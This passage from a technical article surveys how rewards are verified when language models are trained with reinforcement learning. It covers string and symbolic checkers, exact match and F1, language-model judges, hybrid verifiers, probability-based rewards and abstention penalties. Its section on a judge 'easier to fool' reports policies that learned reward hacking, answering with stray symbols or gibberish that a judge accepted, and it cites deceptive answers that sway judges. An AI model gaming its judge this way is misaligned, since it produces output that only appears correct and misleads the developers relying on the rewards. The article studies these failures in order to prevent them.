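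Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the off-by-one error. For decimals, the program could round the answer to the number of digits in the reference, which turns 6.4615 into 6.46. Factual questions also need different tolerances for different kinds of number, such as the ranges Haas and colleagues set by size. A 1% tolerance may suit a crowd estimate, but for George Eliot's year of birth, 1819, it would accept every year from 1801 to 1837.

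### An audit of four verifiers

Xin's audit, a single-author preprint from September 2026, measures false negatives without anyone having to label answers. It rewrites a stored answer in a way that can't change its mathematical meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. The rewritten answer is still correct, so any rejection is a false negative. The audit also finds false positives by making changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer, and checking whether the result is still accepted.

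Xin applied 43 such rewrites to 4,990 answers, about 3,000 from existing mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic. The four verifiers returned 307,420 verdicts in total and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers.

Those figures cover only the forms of answer that Xin judged to be within each verifier's declared scope. The string normaliser's 95.2%, for example, excludes the unreduced fractions it always rejects. The two extremes therefore come from somewhat different sets of pairs. Xin also published the rejection rates for the excluded forms, which makes it possible to work out acceptance over all 31,266 equivalent pairs:

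| Verifier | Accepted, forms within its scope | Accepted, all equivalent pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| String, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The verifiers still differ greatly on the common set, but the string normaliser no longer leads. Its apparent advantage came from a narrower scope.

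The last two rows are settings of the same library, math-verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. A paper that reports using math-verify without giving the setting therefore omits much of what determined its rewards and benchmark scores.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the library's failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. In both settings, the library accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. Xin's result suggests that much of the problem is easier to fix than earlier work implied when it blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

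These shares depend on the mix of tests. About half of all the equivalent pairs were whitespace or punctuation variants. In the LaTeX setting, math-verify rejected 37.2% of those variants and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but the sets contributed little to the total because there were only 634 of them. A policy's real answers would have a different mix. When Xin left out the synthetic answers, the range of acceptance rates narrowed to between 57.5% and 88.3%. The audit includes no training runs, so it doesn't measure how these errors affect a policy.

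The SQuAD rules already delete full stops and line breaks from factual answers, so the main fault that Xin's audit found would rarely affect a name. The remaining differences are in wording.

### Correct answers among the rejected ones

Xu, Li and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, graded the responses and rejected about 226,000 that had a properly boxed answer.

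Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then re-examined each rejected response, and Xu, Li and colleagues counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones. The model gave about a million responses, so the checker accepted at most about 775,000. If all of those were correct, it accepted roughly 90% of the correct answers, which fits the average recall that Gupta and Joshi report for mathematics. A checker can therefore have fairly high recall even when more than a third of its rejections are mistakes, because a capable model gives many more correct answers than wrong ones.

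Most of the wrongly rejected answers involved ordinary language. In one problem, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model boxed "odd". Formatting differences were the next most common, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in the reference and an inequality in the answer. Xin's audit ranks whitespace and punctuation first, partly because it tested other verifiers and partly because its rewrites follow fixed rules, which can add a full stop to an answer but can't paraphrase a sentence. For factual questions, Xu, Li and colleagues' finding is probably the better guide, because their answers are mostly words.

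Some of their answers count as correct only under lenient grading rules. Their list of error types includes an answer of 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%, and 18.8 where the reference is 18.8 degrees. The instructions to the two judging models also contained four worked examples, all of correct answers, which may have encouraged the models to accept answers. A stricter standard would lower the 38.5% somewhat, but the hand check suggests that outright mistakes were rare.

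To see how much this mattered during training, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, using Prime Verifier for the reward, and had language models re-check the responses. About 20% of responses at each step were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. For the other 15%, as in the *Middlemarch* example, the policy had found a right answer but every advantage was still 0.

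### Repairing the rejections

Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. It takes the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training loop runs it only when Prime Verifier has rejected an answer. This adds about 6% to the training time, but TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't remove a false positive and may add new ones.

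The table shows the accuracy of models trained on 5,000 problems with each verifier. HardVerify-Math is the researchers' own set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
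| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, where every question had caused at least one false negative with Prime Verifier. The training problems had also caused false negatives. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The AMC percentages imply a set of 83 questions, so the changes there are one question lost and four gained.

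These small gains may understate the benefit, because the researchers graded the three standard tests with Prime Verifier. A policy trained under that checker had a stronger incentive to write answers in forms it accepts than the policy trained with TinyV did. This disadvantage largely disappears on HardVerify-Math, where a language model did the grading. Repairing false negatives seems to give a clear benefit on questions whose answers rules handle badly, and little benefit on questions that rules can already grade.

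That matters to anyone who selects training questions with simple answers. Xu, Li and colleagues also trained the models on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a dataset of easily checked answers. The resulting models scored 53.01 and 55.82 on HardVerify-Math, lower than even the models trained on harder-to-check problems with the uncorrected checker. The two training sets may also differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap.

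### Exact match and word overlap

Most rule-based rewards for factual questions come from two measures that researchers first used to score tests. Exact match is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to one of the stored answers, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has $m$ words, the stored answer has $n$, and they share $c$, then the precision of the overlap is $c/m$, its recall is $c/n$, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

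$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{c}{m} \cdot \frac{c}{n}}{\frac{c}{m} + \frac{c}{n}} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Precision and recall here refer to words in one answer, not to a verifier's error rates. When there are several stored answers, the score is the highest that any of them gives. With the single reference "Leo Tolstoy", the two measures score these answers as follows:

| Answer | True? | Exact match | F1 |
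|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Tolstoy. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Count Leo Tolstoy | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leo Nikolayevich Tolstoy | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lev Tolstoi | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Aleksey Tolstoy (another Russian writer) | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fyodor Dostoevsky | No | 0 | 0 |

F1 restores most of the credit for answers that include the title or the patronymic, but it scores the wrong Tolstoy higher than a correct transliteration. This problem can be worse with longer answers. If the reference is "the Second Battle of Bull Run" and the policy answers "the First Battle of Bull Run", four of the five words match after articles are removed. The F1 is 0.8, the same as for "Count Leo Tolstoy", although the answer names a different battle, fought a year earlier.

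If the reference is "Leo Tolstoy", a GRPO group might contain the answers "Count Leo Tolstoy", "Lev Tolstoi", "Aleksey Tolstoy" and "Fyodor Dostoevsky". Exact match gives all four a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. F1 gives 0.8, 0, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of about 0.342, so the advantages are about +1.39, −0.95, +0.51 and −0.95. The update makes "Count Leo Tolstoy" more likely, but it also makes the wrong answer "Aleksey Tolstoy" more likely and the correct answer "Lev Tolstoi" less likely.

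### Rewards for models that search

Search-R1 made exact match a standard reward for models that look up facts. When the policy writes a search query between tags, the system pauses generation, inserts three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and lets the policy continue. The policy can search several times before it answers. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference, and the update skips the inserted passages because the policy didn't write them.

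Jin and colleagues trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on seven. Their best 7-billion-parameter model reached an average exact match of 0.431. An untrained model given passages from a single search scored 0.304, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without search scored 0.276, so learning to search helped. But exact match was both the reward and the test, so some of the improvement over untrained models may come from learning to answer in the short form that the references use. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found that a shorter prompt alone raised an untrained model's exact match 6.6-fold.

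Many later projects switched to F1 because partial credit gives a smoother signal. *SAAS* (2026), which trains models to avoid unnecessary searches, uses F1 for accuracy and subtracts a penalty for excess searches only when F1 is exactly 1. So if the reference is "Leo Tolstoy", a model that answers "Count Leo Tolstoy" avoids the penalty no matter how many searches it makes.

The evidence on whether F1 works better is mixed. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, replicated Search-R1 with PPO and changed the reward. Their scores, averaged over seven datasets, were:

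| Training reward | 7B model, exact match | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, exact match | 3B model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on F1 gave lower scores than training on exact match, even when F1 was the test metric, mainly because the policy stopped answering. Its overall score dropped sharply as fewer responses contained an answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu, Lu and colleagues explain that a missing answer gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong one, so training doesn't discourage the policy from leaving questions unanswered. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the policy didn't search and 0.1 if it didn't answer.

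Their explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers. If anything, F1 should encourage attempts, since a partly matching guess gets partial credit. Their main comparison also has no run that adds the penalties to exact match, so the better results in the last row may come more from the penalties than from F1.

Jayadas and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, using three random seeds for each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. Training with exact match gave the worst result with every seed, even when the models were scored by exact match. The best run reached an average of 0.352, compared with 0.092 before training.

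A weak model seldom produces an exact match. With only five responses per question, many questions get no match, and the model learns nothing from them. Jayadas and colleagues therefore expected the choice of reward to matter. They picked each run's best checkpoint using the same tests they reported, which probably raises all the scores somewhat, but the consistent ranking across seeds is harder to dismiss.

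The policy never stopped answering in their F1 runs, even though one version had no reward for format. They also point to a comparison in *R1-Searcher* that favoured F1 at 7 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the conflict. Nobody has yet shown what makes a policy stop answering. For now, exact match seems a reasonable choice for a policy that already gets some answers exactly right, and F1 for one that rarely does, as long as the developer tracks how often the policy answers.

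Developers who use F1 also need to track exact match, because F1 gives partial credit and can stay level while fewer answers match the reference fully. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical failures in this kind of training, describes a search agent whose F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Wan and colleagues replaced both rules with a language model that compares each answer with the reference. In their experiments, this reward produced much better search agents than F1 did. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because another language model from the same family graded the final tests, and the two judges agreed on 97.62% of answers. The agent trained with the judge was therefore trained on nearly the same standard as the test, unlike the F1 agent. But Wan and colleagues also checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and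 found strong agreement with their own, so the test standard appears to have been sound for short answers.

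## Comparing an answer with its reference by language model

A language model can usually tell that "Tolstoi" and "Tolstoy" refer to the same novelist and that "Manet" and "Monet" refer to different painters, because these names appear in its training data. Developers therefore also use language models as verifiers, and researchers call a model in this role a judge. Developers put the question, the reference answer, the policy's answer and the grading rules into a prompt, and a short program extracts the verdict from the judge's output.

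Judging an answer is easier than producing one because the judge's prompt contains the reference. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models as judges with and without it. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% when they removed the reference, and ten other models lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The remaining model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less than 50% accurate with or without the reference.

### SimpleQA's grader

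For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge. It takes the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a single letter that stands for "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even tentatively. An answer that leaves out part of the reference but doesn't contradict it counts as not attempted.

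These definitions leave many cases open, so most of the prompt consists of worked examples. Haas and colleagues later revised the prompt for SimpleQA Verified. The table shows how some awkward answers are graded under each version. The reference is "Malia and Sasha" in every row except the last, where it is "Michelle Obama".

| Question | Answer | Original verdict | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
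| Who are Barack Obama's children? | Probably Malia and Sasha, but I would have to check | Correct | Correct |
| Same | Malia and Sasha, with their full names and dates of birth | Correct | Correct |
| Same | Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Same | One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Same | Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Same | Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |
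| What is the name of Obama's wife? | Michelle | Correct | Correct |

Hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. "Malia" fails because it is presented as the full answer, while a response that gives the same name but is presented as incomplete counts as not attempted. "Michelle" passes because the question makes the surname obvious. Misspelled names also pass if they clearly refer to the same person, so this judge should accept "Lev Tolstoi". It's less clear how it should grade "Tolstoy" alone, since Aleksey Tolstoy was also a novelist and the prompt leaves such cases to the judge.

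The judge accepts extra details unless they contradict the reference. But the reference contains only two names, so the judge can't check the dates of birth against it. This hardly matters in a test of recall, but in training, a policy could add a false date to a correct name and still get the full reward.

The original prompt required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure, so "124k" passed for a reference of "120k" and "113k" failed. One of its examples, meant to show that an answer may omit the unit, breaks this rule by accepting a height of "1.75" where the reference is 1.73 metres. Haas and colleagues replaced the significant-figure rule with acceptable ranges.

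To find weak points in the original prompt, the researchers had the judge grade each response ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many of these corrected an assumption in the question, gave an approximate number, or claimed that the information didn't exist. The revised prompt explicitly covers such responses. It also prevents a policy from gaining by listing several guesses, because a response that never settles on one answer can't be graded correct.

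Wei and colleagues read 300 of the original judge's grades, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two. This fits their check with a third annotator, in which the judge wrongly rejected 15 of 1,000 answers.

Other judges get less information or stricter instructions. Su and colleagues show their judge only the last line of the response and tell it to reject anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. It might reject the hedged answer in the first row. Two developers may therefore reward different answers even if both report using "a language model as judge".

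### How accurate the judges are

Two research groups have published benchmarks called *VerifyBench*, and both compare verdicts with human labels. Yan and colleagues' version, which showed math-verify's weakness on strings, contains 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people labelled each response. Among large general-purpose models, GPT-4o scored 93.2% and Qwen3-32B 95.8%, compared with 45.9% for math-verify. On free-form strings, Qwen3-32B still scored 92.6%. Small models did much worse, with Llama-3.2-3B at 61%, which matters in training because the judge may have to read millions of responses.

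Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored best, at 72.6%. A program that rejected every response would score 70.9%, because 709 of the 1,000 are wrong. The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the responses. If five judges split three to two on every response, their average accuracy can't exceed 60%. The set is useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary use.

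The other benchmark, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), has 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered them, and experts labelled the answers. Li and colleagues compared general-purpose models with models fine-tuned for verification, such as the xVerify series. They also varied whether the judge saw the whole response or only the boxed answer, and whether it could write 8 tokens or about 4,000.

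The table shows three judges that received the whole response. The last column follows from the other figures, assuming that 45% of the responses are correct, as Li and colleagues report.

| Judge | Output limit | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, fine-tuned | 8 tokens | 90.0% | 85.5% | about 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 8 tokens | 83.5% | 93.7% | about 25% |
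| Qwen3-14B, general | 4,000 tokens | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 11% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned verifiers are stricter and general models more inclusive. The first two rows support this, since Qwen2.5-7B misses fewer correct answers than xVerify-8B but accepts about four times as many wrong ones. However, Qwen3-14B matches xVerify-8B's accuracy and has higher recall when its output limit allows it to reason. Models that reason before their verdict produced no valid verdicts when limited to 8 tokens.

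Both benchmarks use fixed sets of responses. In training, the judge's verdicts change the policy, so the judge's mistakes can become more common.

### Rules first, then a judge

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers in both settings. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strength. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses that included general science, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

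They ran three rule-based verifiers on the strongest model's responses. Precision was about 99% or higher in every case. They report an average recall of 86%, but that figure matches only the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two can parse LaTeX and average 92% and 93%. On general science, the three verifiers' recall fell to 35%, 47% and 58%. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the same ranges, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

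The rules also had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complex problems that weaker ones can't, and the rules often mishandle the answers to those problems. A rule-based verifier that works early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

Their remedy is a hybrid verifier, in which a judge looks only at answers that the rules reject, as in TinyV. If the rules have recall $R_{\text{rule}}$, and the judge accepts a share $R_{\text{judge}}$ of the correct answers that the rules reject, the hybrid's recall is

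$$R_{\text{hybrid}} = R_{\text{rule}} + (1 - R_{\text{rule}})\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

On the DeepScaleR dataset, Hugging Face's rule-based verifier had a recall of 0.935. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, used as a judge, recovered half of the correct answers that the verifier missed. The formula gives a combined recall of $0.935 + 0.065 \times 0.50 \approx 0.968$, which matches the measured value. Precision fell slightly, from 0.995 to 0.986, because the judge also accepted some wrong answers. The judge alone had a recall of only 0.774. Small models sometimes overthink easy comparisons, and the rules handle most of those when the two methods are combined.

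Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a different verifier for the reward in each run. The untrained judge is the DeepSeek model above. General-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group fine-tuned for verification. The last column shows results for Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model. In each run with a judge, the same rules checked answers first.

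| Training data and test | Before training | Rules only | Rules + untrained judge | Rules + general-verifier | Rules + own fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 58.7 | not reported | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | not reported | 45.0 | 35.9 |

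On DeepScaleR, adding the untrained judge raised the average by 2.3 points and the training time by 25.7%. Training longer with rules alone didn't close the gap. The largest gain was on AIME, from 15.3 to 20.4.

The third row is closer to factual questions, since WebInstruct-Verified covers subjects such as physics and finance. The rules had a recall of only 47% on this dataset, and the gain from general-verifier was 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about seven of its 198 questions. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate every score. The gains are plausible and similar across the three datasets, but their exact size is uncertain.

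### A more accurate judge that was easier to fool

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small DeepSeek model, expecting it to judge answers better than it did before. They sampled several of its verdicts on each training example, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

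In training on DeepScaleR, the judge's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps. To check whether the answers were improving, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the rewards, and fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and the training judge marked these as correct. Accuracy on the test problems then collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

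The same thing happened on the other two datasets. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the original model.

The comparison is flawed because the two judges differed in their prompts as well as their training. The fine-tuned judge saw the question, but Huang and colleagues showed the untrained judge only the reference and the answer, to reduce overthinking. The fine-tuned judge gave the worse reward despite scoring better on ordinary answers, and its longer prompt may have contributed to the problem.

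Huang and colleagues next tested a range of judges directly by replacing the policy's answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive text, including stray symbols, gibberish and claims that the answer was correct. Judges can accept answers with no content. The small DeepSeek model accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 29.5% after it. Larger models usually accepted fewer deceptive answers, but models of the same size could differ widely. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of all the deceptive answers, while the mathematical version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

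These attack rates don't reliably predict what a policy will exploit in training. The untrained DeepSeek model was almost as easy to fool with stray symbols as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it. Fine-tuning cut the model's acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but gibberish was still one of the two tricks the policy discovered against the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the untrained judge's weaknesses. Chance may also have contributed, because a policy can learn a trick only after it has happened to produce it and been rewarded.

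The safest judges in the test were two xVerify models, which Huang and colleagues call discriminative because they output a verdict without writing out any reasoning. A generative judge writes out its reasoning first, and an answer such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" can steer that reasoning and so affect the verdict. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify model accepted stray symbols in 0.2% of cases and never accepted gibberish.

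It also remained reliable as a training reward. The average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, and the policy reached 21.7 on AIME, slightly above the 20.4 reached with the untrained judge. This is good evidence for xVerify but weaker for discriminative judges in general, since both models come from one project and its training data may explain their robustness. A judge that can't reason may also struggle when a comparison takes several steps. For now, Huang and colleagues recommend rules where they have high precision and recall, a hybrid where they don't, and a discriminative model as the judge.

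### Scores between 0 and 1

A yes-or-no verdict works poorly for some references. Suppose an exam question is how aspirin relieves pain, the reference is "it inhibits the enzyme that makes prostaglandins", and the policy answers "it lowers prostaglandin levels". The answer is true but less specific than the reference, so it may be unclear whether the judge should count it as a match.

Su and colleagues use that uncertainty as the reward. Their judge outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a language model gives each possible output a probability. If $p(1)$ and $p(0)$ are the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts, the soft reward is

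$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if the judge outputs } 1 \\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if the judge outputs } 0 \end{cases}$$

The two probabilities add up to almost 1, so the reward is close to $p(1)$ in both cases. If the judge gives a 70% probability to a match, the reward for the aspirin answer is about 0.7.

With a binary reward, the same judge would output 1 about 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, assuming that it samples its verdict from these probabilities. The average reward would also be 0.7. The soft score therefore removes the randomness of sampling a single verdict, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate, so a judge that is confidently wrong still gives the wrong reward.

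They tested this on the college exam questions that they had converted from multiple choice. The questions cover 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry and economics. They trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and saved the judge's verdicts. They then used 160,000 of these verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter judge, which takes much less compute to run. The table shows the accuracy of policies trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Before training, the policy scored 15.0%.

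| Algorithm | Rule, binary | 7B judge, binary | 7B judge, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The judge gave better results than the rule with all three algorithms, and soft scores did better than binary ones with two of them. With the 72B judge the pattern was similar, except that soft scores lowered results by 1.5 points under REINFORCE++. On school mathematics, binary and soft scores led to nearly the same results, probably because the judge's soft scores were rarely intermediate.

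Su and colleagues grouped the subjects into four broad fields, and with REINFORCE the soft score helped in all of them. The gain was largest in the humanities, from 28.4% to 35.6%, and smallest in science and the social sciences, at 3.7 points each. They don't report results for single subjects such as medicine or economics.

Su and colleagues tried a soft rule-based score that measured the word overlap between the answer and the reference. The policy trained with it scored 3.6 to 9.7 points lower than one trained with the binary rule. Long references contain many words that a correct answer doesn't need, so a concise correct answer gets a low score.

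The accuracy gap between training with the rule and training with the judge widened with more data. As the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the exam questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge. The rule accepted any answer that contained the reference text. Accuracy may have fallen because the policy learned to satisfy this rule without answering the question, although Su and colleagues don't establish the cause.

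These comparisons somewhat favour the smaller judge, because Qwen2.5-72B graded the final tests and also produced the verdicts used to train that judge. A policy trained on those verdicts could learn the 72B model's preferences along with the facts. Su and colleagues checked the test grades against GPT-4o and found a kappa above 0.88 on the exam questions, but two language models can make the same mistakes. Shared preferences probably don't explain all of the gap, which is ten points or more at the larger data sizes.

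### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Another approach has no judge at all. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the 2025 paper that splits a response into reasoning $z$ and a final answer $y$, proposes a method called VeriFree. It starts from the case where an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference $y^*$. After the policy has written its reasoning, its chance of earning the reward is simply the probability that it writes $y^*$ next:

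$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The training program can compute the right-hand side directly by appending the reference to the policy's reasoning and reading off the probability that the policy gives to each of the reference's tokens. It doesn't need to generate or grade an answer.

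VeriFree, like Su and colleagues' soft score, uses a probability in place of a randomly sampled outcome. Su and colleagues use the judge's confidence that an answer matches the reference, while VeriFree uses the policy's own probability of producing the reference text.

The update follows from differentiating the average of this reward over the policy's reasoning:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

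The term with $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the reference. The other term makes the reference more likely after that reasoning, as in ordinary training on example answers. Both terms have more weight when the reasoning already makes the reference likely.

This method has no judge that an opening brace could fool, and it doesn't require running a second model. But like exact match, it gives no credit for a correct answer in other words, so the policy learns the wording of the reference as well as the fact. Suppose the reference for the *Middlemarch* question is "George Eliot". After some reasoning about the author's life, the policy gives "Mary Ann Evans" a probability of 0.80 and "George Eliot" 0.15. It would answer correctly 95% of the time, but the reward is 0.15. If the reasoning in another response mentions the pen name and leads the policy to give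 "George Eliot" a probability of 0.90, the reward is six times as high, although the policy was slightly more likely to be right after the first reasoning.

Long references make this worse, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a policy gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.04. RLPR, a related method from 2025, uses the average of the token probabilities instead, which would be 0.9. It also subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so the policy gets little reward for an answer it could already predict.

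Averaging can hide a factual error, however. Suppose the reference is "the Second Battle of Bull Run" but the policy's answer is the First Battle. The policy might give "Second" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other five words 0.99. Counting each word as one token, the average is about 0.83, while the product is below 0.01. The one word that distinguishes the two battles has little effect on the average, much as it has little effect on the F1 score for the same pair of answers.

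Both methods therefore suit short references with one usual wording, though a rule with a good list of aliases also works well for these. A judge has a clear advantage when the reference is an explanation that a writer could phrase in dozens of ways, as long as the policy doesn't learn to exploit the judge.

### What developers report using

Developers' reports from 2025 describe both rule-based and model-based rewards. DeepSeek relied on rules for R1's reasoning tasks, as did *DAPO*. According to Yan and colleagues, ByteDance adopted a model-based reward for Seed1.5-Thinking to get more precise and robust signals.

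Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues list it among the projects that use rule-based verifiers. Su and colleagues cite its report as an example of a trained reward model that compares answers with references. They say the reward model was trained on about 800,000 mathematical examples. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a developer can check some answers by rule and others with a model.

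## Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

The developer still has to turn each verdict into a number, and the choice of numbers affects what the policy learns even when every verdict is right. This choice matters most when the policy doesn't know the answer and must either guess or abstain. Some graders distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, as SimpleQA's does with its "not attempted" verdict, but a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else gives both the same score.

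### When a guess pays

Suppose the policy's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Under the 1-or-0 reward, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points, while an abstention still earns 0. Answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

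With $L = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $L = 3$ it is 75%. A policy whose guess is 60% likely to be right earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average by answering when $L = 1$, but $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ when $L = 3$. The same verdicts therefore train the policy to answer when $L = 1$ and to abstain when $L = 3$.

A developer can also move the threshold by rewarding abstention with $a$ points. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > (L+a)/(1+L)$, so $L = 1$ with $a = 0.5$ sets the same 75% threshold as $L = 3$ with $a = 0$.

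### What GRPO changes

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number has no effect. Giving −1 instead of 0 to every response that isn't a correct answer therefore changes nothing. The penalty matters only if wrong answers and abstentions get different rewards. The table shows the advantages in three groups of four responses.

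| Group | Penalty $L$ | Each right answer | The abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Same | 1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Same | 3 | +0.76 | +0.15 | −1.68 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Same | 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Same | 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
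| Same | 1 or 3 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |

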